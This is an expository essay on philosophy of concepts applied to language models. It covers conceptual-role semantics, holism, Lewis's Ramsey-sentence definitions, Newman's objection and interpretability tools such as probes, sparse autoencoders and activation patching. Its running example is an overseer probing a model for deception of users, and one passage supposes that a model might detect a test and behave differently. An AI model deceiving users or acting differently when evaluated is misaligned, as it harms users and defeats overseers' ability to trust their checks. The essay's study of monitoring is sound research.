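# Are an AI model's concepts defined by their role, and can people share them?

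## What it means to have a concept and to share one

A concept is what a thinker uses to classify things and reason about them as a kind. Someone with the concept "dog" can tell dogs from foxes and, on hearing that the animal next door is a dog, can conclude that it probably barks. Philosophers and psychologists agree that thinking depends on concepts, but disagree about what sort of thing a concept is, whether it has parts, and what two people must have in common to share one. The last question arises in a new form with large language models (neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next), because people now instruct these models and check them using words like "harm", "honest" and "deceive".

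Suppose an overseer, meaning a person who trains, instructs or checks a model, wants a warning whenever the model deceives its users. She collects a few hundred transcripts, labels each one "deceptive" or "honest", and records the numbers the model computed internally as it processed each one. She then fits a probe, a simple classifier that predicts her labels from those numbers, and names it "deception". Later, the model answers a customer's question about a refund, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe's name comes from the overseer's concept of deception. We still need to ask whether the model has a concept of deception and, if it does, what would make it the same concept as hers.

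Her own concept of deception needs spelling out before anyone can compare it with another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, give the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. To lie is to assert something one does not believe. A feint in football deceives without a lie, and a novelist who writes falsehoods neither lies nor deceives. Whether language models have intentions or beliefs is controversial, so one could define deception without them and call a model deceptive if it keeps giving answers that users predictably misread. But Williams and colleagues argue that searching for deception inside a model only makes sense if deception depends on internal states as well as behaviour and its effects.

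The case raises two questions that people often confuse. The first, about structure, is whether a concept has parts, or ties to other concepts, that make it the concept it is. The second, about sharing, is whether two thinkers have the same concept. Two philosophers can dispute whether deception requires an intention, and they seem to need the same concept of deception to have that dispute, although they disagree about its structure. Conversely, the overseer and the model might each have a concept with parts but not the same concept, if hers is built from "intend" and "false belief" and the model's from "false" and "first person". The answers to the two questions still constrain each other, because another thinker would presumably need whatever belongs to a concept's structure in order to have that concept.

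### Word, concept, representation and content

In the overseer's case, "deception" can refer to four different things. The first is the English word, for which a French speaker would use another. The second is the concept that the word expresses. The third is the representation that carries the concept, which is a pattern of activity in the overseer's brain or a pattern of numbers in the model. The fourth is what the representation is about, namely acts of deceiving. Philosophers call the third the vehicle and the fourth the content. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of neural networks, use "feature" for both vehicle and content. Sometimes they mean a direction in the space of a model's internal states, and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. The word is more useful if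 it refers only to the vehicle, a direction or other geometric structure that someone takes to stand for something.

"Representation" also has a loose and a strict sense. In machine learning it usually means any internal encoding of data that a model can operate on. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why philosophers require more. Suppose dogs regularly cause a certain brain state, and a horse in poor light causes it too. We need a reason to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, rather than that it accurately represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Correlation can't provide one, because the state correlates with both. The probe on the refund conversation has the same problem. The activity it reads may correlate with deception, but it may also correlate with stories about swindlers,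 or with talk of money and excuses. Landau and Keren look for the answer in the state's function, arguing that what a state represents depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it.

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, identify concepts with mental representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists two rival views. One is that a concept is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The other is that a concept is an abstract object, the meaning that a word or a mental state expresses. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke concludes from this second view that one concept can have different mental representations in different individuals. That possibility matters for comparing a person with a network, since nobody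 expects neurons and arrays of numbers to look alike.

People could also share concepts if concepts are mental representations. Gottlob Frege, the nineteenth-century logician, thought that each idea in the mind belongs to only one person, so two people could not grasp the same one. Laurence and Margolis answer that this confuses tokens with types. Two people can utter the same sentence even though they make different noises, because each produces a token of one type. The same may be true of concepts. But this does not solve the overseer's problem, because someone still has to say what makes a state of her brain and a state of the model tokens of the same type. Physical likeness cannot be the criterion. The candidates are sameness of parts, inferences, or reference (the relation between a concept and the things it applies to), or some mixture of them.

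Sorting things the same way may not be enough to share a concept. Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues found that pigeons could sort photographs with trees in them from photographs without. The photographs ranged from close-ups to distant shorelines, and those without trees included celery stalks. Pigeons could also sort photographs of automobiles, but Laurence and Margolis doubt that a pigeon has the concept "automobile". They suggest that the human concept may be tied to others, such as "artifact", that play no part in a pigeon's thinking. The overseer has weaker evidence than Herrnstein had, because his pigeons did the sorting themselves, while her probe sorts using activity that the model may use for something else or not use at all.

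### How one concept may depend on others

A concept's conceptual role is the pattern of inferences and beliefs it takes part in. To define this role, Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, starts with everything that causes a thought and everything the thought causes, then removes the causes and effects that have nothing to do with meaning. If gloomy thoughts weaken the immune system, for example, that effect is not part of what they mean. Three views differ on how much of the remainder goes into meaning.

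Holism is the view that the meanings of all the words or concepts in a system depend on one another, so that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* puts it, a change in any one of them changes all the rest. Molecularism ties each meaning to a small set of others. For example, "kill" might depend on "cause" and "die", and "deceive" on "cause", "false" and "believe". Atomism is the view that each word or simple concept has its meaning independently of the others, usually through some link with things in the world. An atomist can accept that people draw many inferences about deceivers, but denies that any of those inferences makes the concept of deceiving what it is.

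Holism, molecularism and atomism set very different standards for whether the overseer and the model share a concept. Holism draws support from how scientists test and learn whole theories, and its strict form implies that one difference of belief between her and the model gives them different concepts. A molecularist would require agreement on a few central inferences, and an atomist might require none.

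On any of these views, a concept's "structure" can mean two things. Laurence and Margolis describe a Containment Model, on which one concept has others as literal parts, and nobody can think the whole without thinking the parts. The concept "dropped the accordion" contains the concept "accordion", just as the sentence "Tony dropped the accordion" contains the word. On their Inferential Model, a concept is related to the others in its structure by a disposition to make inferences. "Colour" may belong to the structure of "red" even though a person can think of a tomato as red without using the concept "colour", as long as she is ready to infer that a red thing is coloured.

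A researcher would look for different things under the two models of concepts. If "deceive" contains "false belief", then whatever represents "false belief" in the AI model should be active whenever "deceive" is. If the two are linked by inference, finding "false belief" inactive on some occasion doesn't rule out the link, and the researcher has to find out what the AI model would go on to conclude.

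A single model of conceptual structure need not fit every concept. "Deceive the auditor" plausibly contains "deceive" and "auditor" as parts, while "deceive" itself may have only inferential ties to "false" and "believe". Laurence and Margolis distinguish four functions that structure can serve. It can determine what a concept applies to by combining the contributions of simpler concepts. It can explain something other than content, such as quick sorting. It can add to the content without affecting what the concept applies to. Or it can support the mechanism that keeps the concept connected to things in the world. In principle, either parts or inferential ties could serve any of these functions, so theories that look like competitors may be describing different functions.

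Laurence and Margolis themselves suggest that a concept has an unstructured core, whose link to the world settles what the concept applies to, with a prototype (a summary of typical cases) and perhaps a small theory attached. A person with a concept of this kind would at first take the man with the forged invoice for a deceiver, because he fits the prototype, but would reconsider on learning that he believed the invoice was genuine. It is hard to say where such a concept ends. Nearly everyone believes that birds are smarter than rocks, but this hardly seems to belong to the concept "bird", whereas "flies" perhaps does. Laurence and Margolis propose a guideline, which they admit is sketchy: count structure that is universal or nearly so, or that appears as a matter of psychological necessity. They had people in mind, and extending the guideline to models would take a further argument.

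Philosophers use "role" to mean conceptual role, the inferences a concept takes part in. In work on tensor products, a way of encoding structured items as vectors, "role" means a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence. When "Ana deceived Ben" becomes "Ben deceived Ana", the two names swap positions, but the concept "deceive" keeps all its inferences. It is clearer to call such a position a "slot" and use "role" only for the inferences.

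### What researchers can measure inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the input is $a^{(0)} = x$ and each later layer computes

$$a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big).$$

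A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. In large models, $d$ is in the thousands. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the numbers. The carrier of a concept could be a single number, a direction, or something less simple.

**Linear probes.** The overseer's probe takes the activation vector $a$ from one layer and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

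where $p$ is the estimated probability that the transcript is deceptive. She adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ matches her labels as well as it can, and she leaves the model alone. With only two dimensions, $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and $a = (1.5, 0.5)$, the sum is $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and $p$ is about 0.82, so the probe fires.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probes became popular in the mid-2010s, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations held such things as syntactic categories or sentence length. A probe measures whether information is present in a form that a weighted sum can read. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limit with refusal, a model's declining to answer a harmful request. If activations predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute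 it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Similarly, the refund probe could score well by reading "this customer is angry" if the deceptive transcripts in the overseer's collection happened to feature angry customers.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A common version computes

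$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i .$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, each $d_i$ is a dictionary direction of length one, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The squared term penalises bad reconstructions, and the sum, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Training uses no labels. A researcher or another model later examines the texts on which a feature is active and names it, so a label such as "deception" is added after training, whereas a probe needs it from the start.

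An autoencoder gives one of many possible decompositions of a vector. The activation $(1.5, 0.5)$ equals $1.5$ times $(1, 0)$ plus $0.5$ times $(0, 1)$. It also equals $1.125$ times $(1, 0)$ plus $0.625$ times $(0.6, 0.8)$. The penalty favours the second because its coefficients sum to 1.75 rather than 2, which has no bearing on whether either dictionary has a direction for deception. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a trained autoencoder as evidence of a sparse description that reconstructs the training data well, but not yet as evidence that the description is unique. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single right decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and different divisions of a network may likewise suit different purposes.

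**Interventions.** Here the researcher changes the activations and watches what happens downstream. In ablation she removes something. She runs the model on a prompt and notes the output, then runs it again, and at a chosen layer sets a component to zero or to its average value, or subtracts a direction. The later layers carry on from the altered activations, and she compares the two outputs. Subtracting the probe's direction from the vector above gives

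$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{w \cdot w}\, w = (1.5, 0.5) - 0.5\,(2, -1) = (0.5, 1).$$

The probe's score falls to about 0.27, which follows from arithmetic. The experiment tests whether the model's answer about the refund also changes.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. For example, the two runs might use short stories in which a seller tells a buyer that a car's faulty brakes are fine. In one story the seller knows the brakes are faulty, and in the other he believes they are fine. Each story ends with the question "Did the seller deceive the buyer?"

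1. Run the model on the story with the knowing seller and store the activations at one layer and one token.
2. Run it on the story with the sincere seller and record the probability of "yes".
3. Run the sincere story again, put the stored activations in at the matching place, and let the later layers finish.
4. Compare the new probability of "yes" with the recorded one.

If the probability rises, something at that place differs between the stories and affects the model's answer. It could be a representation of what the seller intended, or only a trace of the word "knows".

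Ablation and patching measure causal dependence, which neither a probe nor an autoencoder does by itself. The researcher sets an internal state $h$ to a value $\tilde h$ of her choosing and compares the resulting distribution of outputs $y$, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, with the ordinary $p(y)$. According to Joshi and colleagues, this can show that intervening at that place changes the behaviour under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism or that the effect will survive on new kinds of prompt. Interventions still come closest to the idea of a conceptual role, because that idea is a claim about what leads to what. If the state that activates the probe carries anything like the overseer's concept, strengthening that state in the story of the sincere seller should change what the model concludes about his intentions as well as whether it uses the word "deceived".

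## The view that a concept is its place in a theory

On the theory-role account, a concept is the concept it is because of its place in a theory that its holder accepts. Block introduces the idea of a conceptual role with the example of a physics student who learns about force, mass and acceleration together. The equation $f = ma$ relates the three without defining any one of them, and she comes to understand each by learning how it bears on the other two. "Theory" here covers everyday assumptions about people as well as physics, so "deceive" would be the concept it is because of its connections with "believe", "false", "trust" and many other concepts.

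The account explains how people can apply a concept to cases they have never considered, even when no physical feature defines it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, ask what makes something a postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. No physical feature seems essential, and people understand the word without having considered every possible stamp. They do know that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people could therefore see at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

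Roles also explain how two concepts can apply to the same thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone who doesn't know this may look for one at dawn and the other at dusk. The different roles of the two concepts in their thinking can explain this behavior, but the planet alone can't. "Perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, yet engineers can reason about why such a machine would fail.

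### From whole theories to conceptual roles

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, wrote in 1950 that a statement's meaning is reflected in "the totality of its logical relationships" to the other statements of its language. A year later W. V. Quine wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". The case for such claims starts from how evidence bears on a theory. Suppose an overseer predicts that a deceptive model will misstate the refund policy, but the model states it correctly. She could conclude that the model isn't deceptive, that it had detected a test, or that deceiving this customer served no purpose. Her prediction depended on several assumptions, and its failure doesn't show which of them is false.

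Verificationists held that a statement's meaning is its method of verification. If they were right, and evidence bears only on groups of statements, then no statement has its meaning alone. But someone can accept the point about evidence and reject verificationism. Other versions of the theory-role account avoid relying on verificationism by starting from inference and use.

Wilfrid Sellars compared using a language to playing a game with three kinds of move, which Rapaport describes in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*. A speaker can enter the game from an observation, as when she sees drops on the window and thinks "it's raining". She can move within it by inferring "the streets will be wet", and she can leave it by acting, for example by picking up an umbrella. On this view, to say that the German word "rot" means red is to say that it plays the role in German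 that "red" plays in English.

Sellars's treatment of "rot" suggests that two thinkers share a concept if something in each of them plays the same role. A state of a language model would carry the concept "deceive" if it played the same role in the model as "deceive" plays in the overseer's thinking. It wouldn't matter what the state consisted of, just as a chess bishop can be made of wood or ivory.

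Gilbert Harman held that words get their meanings from the thoughts and concepts they express, and that concepts get their contents from their functional role in a person's psychology. Rapaport extends this to a computer program called Cassie, whose "mind" is a network of linked nodes. Cassie can connect the sentence "snow is white" to much that is already in its network. It can also build nodes for the new words in Lewis Carroll's "all mimsy were the borogoves", but it has almost nothing to link them to. Rapaport concludes that understanding comes in degrees and increases with the number of links. But having many links isn't enough for two networks to share a concept, because each might have hundreds of links to "deceive" with very few in common.

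According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Block's version, conceptual role semantics, divides meaning into two parts. The narrow part is something like conceptual role and is used to explain a person's thinking and behaviour, while the wide part concerns reference and truth. Block can therefore accept that roles alone don't fully capture what words apply to.

### Defining two concepts at once

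Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, showed how to define terms together without a circle when they get their meaning partly from each other. If "deception" and "trust" are related in this way, it might otherwise seem that nobody could learn either without already having the other. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. His listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z. But if the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X must be Plum.

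We can do the same with a small theory of deception and trust:

1. Trust in a person tends to make someone believe what that person tells her.
2. Deception tends to make its target believe something that the person practising it takes to be false.
3. When the target learns the truth, deception tends to destroy her trust in the person who practised it.

We can treat "deception" and "trust" as the new terms and assume that we already understand all the others, including "believe", "false" and "tell". Lewis calls the new terms T-terms and the old ones O-terms. An O-term is any term that people understood before the theory was proposed, whether or not it describes something observable.

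Now join the three sentences into one and replace the new terms with variables, $x$ for "deception" and $y$ for "trust". The result, $T[x, y]$, reads: "$y$ in a person tends to make someone believe what that person tells her; $x$ tends to make its target believe something that the person practising it takes to be false; and when the target learns the truth, $x$ tends to destroy her $y$ in the person who practised it." Any pair of things that fits this description is a realization of the theory. The claim that at least one pair fits is the theory's Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

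$$\exists x\, \exists y\; T[x, y].$$

Lewis wants each term to name its part of the only pair that fits. With $\iota x$ for "the $x$ such that", the definitions are

$$\text{deception} = \iota x\, \exists y\, \forall u\, \forall v\, \big(T[u, v] \leftrightarrow (u = x \wedge v = y)\big),$$

$$\text{trust} = \iota y\, \exists x\, \forall u\, \forall v\, \big(T[u, v] \leftrightarrow (u = x \wedge v = y)\big).$$

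In words, deception is the first member of the only pair of things of which the theory is true. Neither "deception" nor "trust" appears on the right-hand side, so someone who understood only the old terms could learn both new ones at once.

But the three-sentence theory fails Lewis's requirement that only one pair fit. Lying could replace deception as $x$, with trust still as $y$, because lying also tends to make people believe what the liar takes to be false and destroys trust when the truth comes out. In such a case, Lewis would say that the new terms name nothing. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap would have let them name one of the pairs without settling which, but Lewis thinks scientists can reasonably hope for theories that only one set of things fits. Adding a fourth sentence, "Some deception involves no assertion," would exclude lying, which always involves assertion, while a football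 player's feint deceives without it. Further sentences might be needed to exclude other rivals, and each one makes it less likely that two pairs fit but more likely that none does.

A theory can also be slightly wrong. If most people go on trusting those who deceive them, sentence 3 is false, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody has ever deceived anyone. Lewis lets the terms name whatever comes closest to fitting the theory, if it comes close enough and nothing else comes equally close. In the 1972 paper, he applies the method to everyday psychology. He collects the platitudes that everyone knows about mental states and how they cause behaviour, and requires only that most of them be true. He doesn't think anyone actually introduced words like "pain" and "belief" by proposing a theory. He calls this story a myth, but a good one if the words mean what they would have meant had it been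 true.

The definitions so far are of deception itself, which is something people do to each other. The method can also pick out the internal state that carries a thinker's concept of deception, if we start from a theory about the thinker's states. For example, the state might arise when a speaker seems to say something he believes is false, and lead the thinker to doubt the speaker's other statements. Lewis imagines a machine about which we know only rules of the form "in this state, that input produces this output and that next state". Someone who later learns exactly how the machine works can find out which physical states follow the rules. If only one set of states does, we can deduce that those are the states in the rules.

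In principle, a researcher could identify a model's concept of deception this way. She would have to describe the concept's role and prove that only one internal state fills it. A probe for deception does neither, since it shows only that some of the model's activity correlates with her labels. If two separate states each did everything in the description, the description would not single out either one as the concept.

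### Newman's objection

Lewis's definitions depend on "believe", "tell" and "false" already having their meanings. The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 why we can't replace those terms with variables as well and leave only a pattern of relations, as someone who thinks that all concepts get their content from a theory might want to do. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Demopoulos and Friedman reconstruct Newman's argument in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

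Suppose four people share an office. Ana and each of her three colleagues distrust one another, while the colleagues trust each other. If we describe only the structure, we can say that there is a relation that holds between one of the four and each of the others, and between no other two. We can label Ana $a$ and her colleagues $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using the letters from an example of Newman's. The relation "has a label from a different alphabet" then holds between exactly the same pairs as distrust does, so the structural statement would be true even if everyone in the office trusted everyone else.

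Newman's point is that one can organise any collection of things to have a given structure, provided there are the right number of them. A purely structural statement therefore gives only the number of things. Russell agreed, and wrote to Newman that his own claims about structure were "either false or trivial" and that he was somewhat ashamed not to have noticed.

Demopoulos and Friedman show that Ramsey sentences face the same trouble if only the terms for observable things keep their meanings. Suppose a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true. Then its Ramsey sentence is also true, given the right number of objects, because set theory guarantees that some relations with the required pattern exist. If the only fixed terms in a theory of deception described sounds and movements, its Ramsey sentence would be true whenever the theory got those right.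 We would learn nothing more from it about what goes on in people who deceive.

The natural reply is to let more terms keep their ordinary meanings. Lewis had already given this reply to the philosopher John Winnie, who had published a proof that no theory can have a unique realization. Winnie let terms like "bigger than" change meaning when applied to unobservable things, and Lewis saw no reason to allow this. The theory of deception contains "believe", "false" and the causal phrase "tends to make". If these keep their ordinary meanings, the trick with the labels fails, because having a Latin label doesn't make anyone believe what Ana says.

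The reply answers Newman's objection for the theory of deception, but it also limits the theory-role account. A theory can define some concepts by means of others, but if every term became a variable at once, the objection would return. Something besides the pattern therefore has to fix the meanings of the remaining terms. Carnap once proposed to exclude arbitrary relations by allowing only "founded" ones, roughly those that are natural or that people can experience. He also proposed to count foundedness as a basic notion of logic, but Demopoulos and Friedman call it absurd to treat the resulting definition as purely logical.

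Some researchers in artificial intelligence have been more optimistic. Rapaport quotes Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who thought that if every item in an enormous knowledge base were renamed "G001", "G002" and so on, we could still work out each original name "using our knowledge of the world". We would then be relying on concepts that already have their meanings.

Some philosophers deny that the objection succeeds even against purely structural accounts. *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (2005) disputes that Ramsey sentences are trivially true. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, describes a reading on which structural knowledge is far from trivial, because from it we learn how objects are related, though not which objects they are. Learning this about a model's states would be a real discovery, but the overseer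 still wouldn't know whether one of them concerned deception.

### Concepts as theories in psychology

Psychologists have a version of this account, called the theory theory, in which people's concepts depend on their informal theories of the world. In the older prototype theory, a concept is a summary of typical cases, and people apply it to whatever resembles that summary. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts*, the theory theory gained support from dissatisfaction with prototype theory, which had concepts adjust passively to new examples and left little room for people to revise them actively.

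In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that resemblance does not explain why some categories make sense and others don't. "Prime numbers or apples" seems to be no category at all until we imagine Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. Primes and apples then form a reasonable category, "topics of conversation with Wilma", though they resemble each other no more than before. In the same year Susan Carey published her work on children's understanding of living things, which theory theorists cite as evidence that concepts change in groups when a child's theory changes.

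To test the role of theories, Frank Keil told children a story in which doctors shaved some of a raccoon's fur, dyed the rest black with a white stripe, and put a sac of smelly liquid inside it. He then showed them a picture of what looked like a skunk and asked which animal it was. Most kindergartners, the youngest group, said it was a skunk. By about the age of ten, most children said it was still a raccoon. When a similar story turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder. The older children evidently thought that being a raccoon depends on something deeper than appearance, but they did not think this about being a bird feeder.

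Keil's result is hard to explain if people classify only by resemblance, since the altered animal looked like a skunk to everyone. The experiment shows that beliefs guide how people use a concept, but it would take a philosophical argument to show that beliefs also determine which concept it is. A five-year-old and a ten-year-old who answer differently might have different concepts of a raccoon. They might also share one concept and disagree about whether surgery can change an animal's kind, which is how we would usually describe two adults who gave different answers.

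### The argument for holism

The theory-role account says that some of a concept's connections make it the concept it is, but doesn't yet say which. Holists answer that all of them do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form of their argument:

1. At least some of the inferences that people draw with a word help to make up what it means.
2. If some of those inferences do this, they all do.
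3. So every inference that people draw with a word helps to make up what it means.

Step 2 is the surprising one, and holists support it by challenging anyone to find a principled way to separate the inferences that fix meaning from those that merely express beliefs. Doing so would seem to require a distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had explained this distinction without relying on notions, such as sameness of meaning, that needed explaining just as much. He also thought people could give up any statement if they made enough changes elsewhere in their theory.

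His doubts arise easily with the word "deceive". It seems to be part of the word's meaning that a victim of deception has a false belief, and a fact about the world that deceivers tend to lose people's trust. The claim that deceivers intend to produce false beliefs is harder to classify. Philosophers who adopt the standard definition count it as part of the meaning. But someone who calls a model deceptive because users predictably misread its answers rejects that claim, and still seems to be talking about deception.

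If every inference counts toward a word's meaning, each word is connected to every other. "Squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". Critics object that strict holism therefore makes meaning unstable, since any difference in belief would make a difference in every meaning.

Atomists usually reject step 1, because they think a word like "squirrel" gets its meaning from some causal link with squirrels. This is less plausible for "unless" or "quickly", which don't stand for kinds of thing one could point to. Molecularists accept step 1 and reject step 2. Their best cases come from logic. For example, someone who refused to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" would hardly have the concept "and". Outside logic, their position is harder to defend, because critics such as Tyler Burge and Timothy Williamson argue that a person can coherently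 doubt an inference that was supposed to fix meaning. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore think that anyone who gives up atomism will struggle to find a good reason to stop short of holism.

Step 2 needs more than the lack of a sharp line, since Everest is clearly a mountain even though no sharp line separates hills from mountains. Quine's challenge is stronger because he doubted that there was any difference of the required kind, even in the clear cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have become more hopeful over the past few decades that some version of the distinction works, though the matter remains controversial.

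On Lewis's view, a theory can fix meanings without each of its sentences being analytic. The only analytic claim is that either pains and other mental states don't exist or most of our platitudes about them are true, so any single platitude could be false. This greatly weakens examples in which someone doubts one inference, but it doesn't settle which beliefs count as platitudes. Lewis includes those that are common knowledge, and by that test "birds are smarter than rocks" might have to be part of the theory of birds.

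Even if atomism and molecularism are both false, it does not follow that holism is true. At most, it follows that the facts that determine the meanings of our words all depend on one another. A student's final grade may depend on every mark she received, but one mark can change without changing the grade. Meaning may depend on use in the same way. To rule this out, a holist has to show that every change in use changes meaning, which requires a positive theory of how use determines meaning.

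Holists also seem committed to saying that all our beliefs are true. If every inference a person makes with "deceive" helps fix the word's meaning, then every one of them looks analytic, or true in virtue of meaning. Block denies this because the roles he has in mind make up only narrow meaning, which has no truth conditions, and something without truth conditions can't be analytic. His answer is consistent, but it makes wide meaning indispensable, because only wide meaning allows a belief about deception to be true or false.

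### Conceptual roles in language models

Piantadosi and Hill claim that language models likely already have some of the conceptual roles that give human concepts their meaning. They were replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meanings because nothing connects its words to objects. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They don't claim that models capture human concepts perfectly.

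Piantadosi and Hill expect that a model can learn at least part of a concept's role from text alone, because people whose own concepts have such roles wrote the text. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity caused the movement. Likewise, a system that learns to predict what people write may have to recover some of the relations between concepts that led them to write it. The analogy shows that such learning is possible in principle, and Piantadosi and Hill agree that whether models actually do it is an empirical question.

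On this view, to find out whether a model has a concept, researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They can't infer the answer from its architecture, training data or training objective. This undercuts the familiar arguments that a model lacks the concept "deceive" because it "only predicts the next word", and that it has the concept because it has read millions of stories about deception.

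Some of the evidence that Piantadosi and Hill offered in 2022 falls short of their own standard. They cite models' success at tasks such as answering questions and extending stories, which is evidence about outputs. They also cite studies in which the similarities among a model's word representations match people's judgments. These studies examine the model's internal states, but a model could represent two words similarly without drawing any conclusion about one from the other. For example, the representations of "deceive" and "trust" could be similar because writers often use the words in the same passages. To establish a conceptual role, a researcher would have to show what a state leads to as well as what it resembles.

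They also give a simple example of a role, the logical symbol AND, which means conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Suppose a researcher finds two states in a network, $p$ and $q$, and an operation that gives $p$ when both inputs are $p$ and $q$ in every other case:

| Inputs | Output | If $p$ is "true" and $q$ is "false" | If $p$ is "false" and $q$ is "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
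| $p, p$ | $p$ | true and true gives true | false or false gives false |
| $p, q$ | $q$ | true and false gives false | false or true gives true |
| $q, p$ | $q$ | false and true gives false | true or false gives true |
| $q, q$ | $q$ | false and false gives false | true or true gives true |

The operation is "and" if $p$ is "true", but "or" if $p$ is "false". Finding "not" and the other basic operations wouldn't show which interpretation is right, because swapping true and false throughout preserves the whole pattern. This resembles Newman's problem on a small scale. The researcher can solve it by finding a link to something outside the pattern, for instance that $p$ leads the model to assert a sentence and $q$ leads it to deny one.

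In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024, revised 2025), Arai and Tsugawa propose that Robert Brandom's philosophy of language suits these models. Brandom locates meaning in the norms that govern inferences among language users, so meaning depends on more than what happens inside one thinker. Arai and Tsugawa see a source of such norms in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They think their approach lets them stay neutral about whether models have minds.

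Arai and Tsugawa reject the view that meaning consists in truth conditions partly because it would make language models' sentences meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. Critics of the models, such as Bender and Koller, could accept that conclusion, because they deny the argument's assumption that the sentences have meaning. The appeal to human feedback also needs more support, since a person may prefer an answer because it is polite or flattering, and ranking it highly doesn't correct any inference in it. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge tensions between Brandom's philosophy and the way models process language, and call for further empirical work.

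The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds another argument for holism, based on language models. If a word's meaning is its pattern of occurrence among other words, then each meaning depends on the rest of the language, and some philosophers now suggest that this is true of human language too. However, a word's pattern of occurrence differs from its inferential role. "Honest" and "dishonest" occur in many of the same sentences, but people draw opposite conclusions from them.

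## The view that concepts are atoms or are built from parts

The thought that Ana deceived Ben and the thought that Ben deceived Ana both involve the concept "deceive". Philosophers usually say that thoughts have concepts as constituents, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls relatively uncontroversial. A constituent is a part of a complex representation that is present whenever the whole is.

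The claim that word-sized concepts have parts of their own is much more controversial. The standard definition of deception suggests that "deceive" consists of "intend", "cause", "false" and "belief". If so, nobody could think about deceiving without also thinking about false belief. Some philosophers hold that "deceive" has no parts at all. They can still accept that thoughts have parts, just as a sentence is made of words although the word "dog" contains no smaller words.

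Jerry Fodor held that word-sized concepts have no parts. He was also an atomist, meaning he claimed that having one concept never requires having any other, in the definition that Stainton and Viger (2000) quote. He meant this about simple concepts, since nobody could have "brown cow" without "brown". Showing that a concept has no parts would not be enough to establish atomism, because the concept could still depend on others. For example, a defender of the theory-role account might agree that "deceive" has no parts, yet insist that nobody has it without being ready to draw inferences about beliefs.

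### Fodor's five conditions

Fodor defended atomism in *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998). He assumed that thoughts are representations in the head with a structure like that of sentences, and that thinking consists of computations on them. Given this assumption, he set five conditions on any theory of concepts, which he called fallible but not negotiable:

1. Concepts are particular things in the mind that act as causes and effects.
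2. Concepts apply to things in the world. Greycat the cat falls under "cat", and Dumbo the elephant doesn't.
3. Concepts are constituents of thoughts and often of one another, and a complex representation gets its content from the contents of its constituents.
4. People learn quite a lot of their concepts.
5. Concepts are public, so many people can and do share them.

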